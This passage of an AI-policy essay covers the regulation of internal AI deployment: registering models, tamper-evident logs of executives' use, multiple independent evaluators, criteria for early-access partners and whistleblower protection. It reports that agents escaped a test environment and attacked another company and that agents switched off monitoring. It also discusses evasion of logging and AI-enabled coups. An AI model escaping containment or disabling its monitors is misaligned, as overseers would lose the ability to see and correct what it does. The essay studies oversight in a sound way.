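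They support the idea by pointing to other dangerous things that the United States regulates before anyone sells them. Their clearest example is biological agents such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess or use one of the listed agents, even if it never intends to sell anything. To register, it submits a security plan that covers its buildings, stocks and computer systems, a biosafety plan, and a plan for responding to accidents. The attorney general also carries out a security risk assessment of the applicant.

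The comparison fits AI well in one important respect, which is that the danger begins with possession. A dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory that never meant to release it, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company. It therefore makes little sense for the rules to begin with sale. Vetting the people who handle the material and requiring plans for accidents also carry over to AI.

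The permit system for dangerous pathogens works less well as a guide to when AI developers should register a model. Regulators can list the Ebola virus in advance because they know what it does. A developer may not know that a model is dangerous until staff have trained and tested it, and by then the developer already has the model it would need permission to possess. Models are also harder to track. Staff can copy one in minutes and retrain each copy for a different purpose, so an inventory could be out of date within hours. The number of users differs too. Pathogen permits are designed for a few specialists in a sealed room, but a developer wants hundreds or thousands of staff to use its best model every day. Applying the same system to them would either be very expensive or require many exceptions.

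A workable version might register the developer and its facilities in advance, then require a short notice for each new model before staff begin regular work with it. Regulators would still have to define when regular work begins, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests two tests. One is based on what the model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it into sensitive systems. This matches the risk fairly well but relies on the company's description. The other is based on the total computing power used to run the model, which is easier to verify but would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Requiring notice when a model meets either test would make evasion harder, since a company would have to both misdescribe the work and keep computation low.

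The main objection is that governments can misuse information too. Officials who read a report on an unreleased model would learn which company had the most useful system and what it could do. Foreign spies would want to read the report, and parts of the White House's framework have already leaked. Agencies would therefore need secure storage and staff who can understand the reports. Sending the same report to a legislative committee or a second agency would make it harder for one group of officials to exploit it, but would also give it another place to leak from.

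### Records of what leaders do with a model

Rules for staff don't help much if the chief executive can ignore them. The argument about AI-enabled coups depends on a few people using a powerful system secretly, and an executive might also use one for less dramatic purposes, such as identifying employees likely to complain. Stix and colleagues recommend system logs, alerts for unusual patterns of use, and records that auditors can review later, all for internal use in general. To prevent abuse at the top, these records would have to cover directors and executives on the same terms as everyone else, and someone outside management would have to be able to read them.

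The obvious problem is that leaders can usually tell the people who run the logging system what to do. The model might help as well, given what OpenAI has reported about agents that switched off monitoring. One safeguard uses the kind of cryptographic fingerprint that Anthropic publishes for software flaws. At the end of each day, the company would compute

today's fingerprint = H(today's log + yesterday's fingerprint)

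where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. The company would send only the code to an outside body. If someone later deleted a conversation from March, the fingerprint for that day would no longer match, and neither would any of those after it. The outside body could detect the change without ever having read the logs.

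This method proves only that nobody altered the record afterwards. It can't show that the record was complete, because an executive might run an unlogged copy of the model on separate machines. The company would also need to account for its computing power, so that heavy secret use would leave an unexplained gap, though light use might still go unnoticed.

Keeping such logs would take little computing power compared with running the models. Privacy would be a bigger concern, since executives may discuss legal advice, takeovers or an employee's illness with a model. Auditors could start with patterns of use and open individual conversations only for a stated reason and with a second person's approval. Executives would still object to outsiders being able to read any of their conversations, but they have the most power to misuse the system, so their use should be open to checks like everyone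 else's.

### Several outside bodies and open criteria for partners

A single evaluator can miss a problem, run out of time or become too friendly with the company. If it is the only outsider with access, nobody else can correct it. Suppose that each evaluator has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one finds it is

with one evaluator: 40%

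with three evaluators: 1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%

OpenAI has given four organisations access, but each has a different task, so they don't provide this kind of protection. If Transluce overlooks a fault in OpenAI's tests for deception, METR probably won't find it while studying a training run. For that protection, a company would have to let at least two bodies examine the same question separately. They are also more likely to miss the same faults if the company chooses both of them and shows them the same documents it has selected. A regulator or a university could choose one of them instead.

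More evaluators mean more people who could leak a company's secrets and more work for the staff who answer their questions. Companies will object most to the risk of leaks. They could reduce it by having evaluators work on company computers, as METR's researchers already do at Anthropic, but some risk would remain.

Choosing early-access partners raises a different problem, because early access is valuable to them. Without clear criteria, a company left out of Project Glasswing or the US government's trusted-partner programme can't tell whether it was judged too risky, wasn't important enough or lacked the right connections.

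Published criteria would give applicants grounds for appealing a refusal. Anthropic's newer Cyber Verification Program already provides this to some extent. The extra work for staff would be small, mostly assessing more applications and explaining refusals. Detailed criteria could help a criminal group disguise itself as a suitable applicant, so a developer could publish its main standards and keep its methods for detecting fraud secret, as banks do.

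Outsiders couldn't tell from the published criteria alone whether the developer followed them. The developer could also publish how many organisations applied, how many it accepted in each sector and country, and the most common reasons for refusal. It could keep partners' names confidential where publicity would make them targets. An outside reviewer could then compare a sample of decisions with the criteria. Where the government helped choose partners, the reviewer would also have to examine the officials' advice, or favouritism could shift from the developer's decisions to that advice.

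### Protecting staff who report concerns

Every rule on internal use depends partly on employees, since they may be the only people who know that a company has broken it. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the law's protections cover people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

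That definition leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a misuse of early access. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might see that someone is running an unlogged copy of a model. A chief executive's personal assistant might learn what the executive asks the model to do. Neither job involves managing safety risks, so neither person would clearly qualify.

Stix and colleagues propose a secure and anonymous reporting system run by an independent third party. It would pass reports to the overseeing board and, where necessary, to government agencies. They want clear penalties for retaliation, including less obvious kinds such as moving someone to a worse job. They would extend this protection to outside evaluators who keep to their agreement. Labenz would have benefited from such a system in 2022.

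Mikita Balesni, one of Stix's co-authors, was among the safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired over information-sharing. The public accounts don't show whether OpenAI had good grounds. The case illustrates the main objection to strong protection, which is that companies have real secrets, including some that would help an attacker, and a well-meaning employee can do harm by passing them to the wrong person. But a company can also present retaliation as a security measure.

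A protected channel to an official body with suitable clearance would deal with much of this conflict. Employees could report everything they know without publishing it, and a company that fired someone for using the channel would have to justify the firing to a tribunal. The body would receive some mistaken or malicious complaints, and investigating them would take money and technical skill. These drawbacks seem acceptable because most other ways of finding out what happens inside a company depend on the company's permission.
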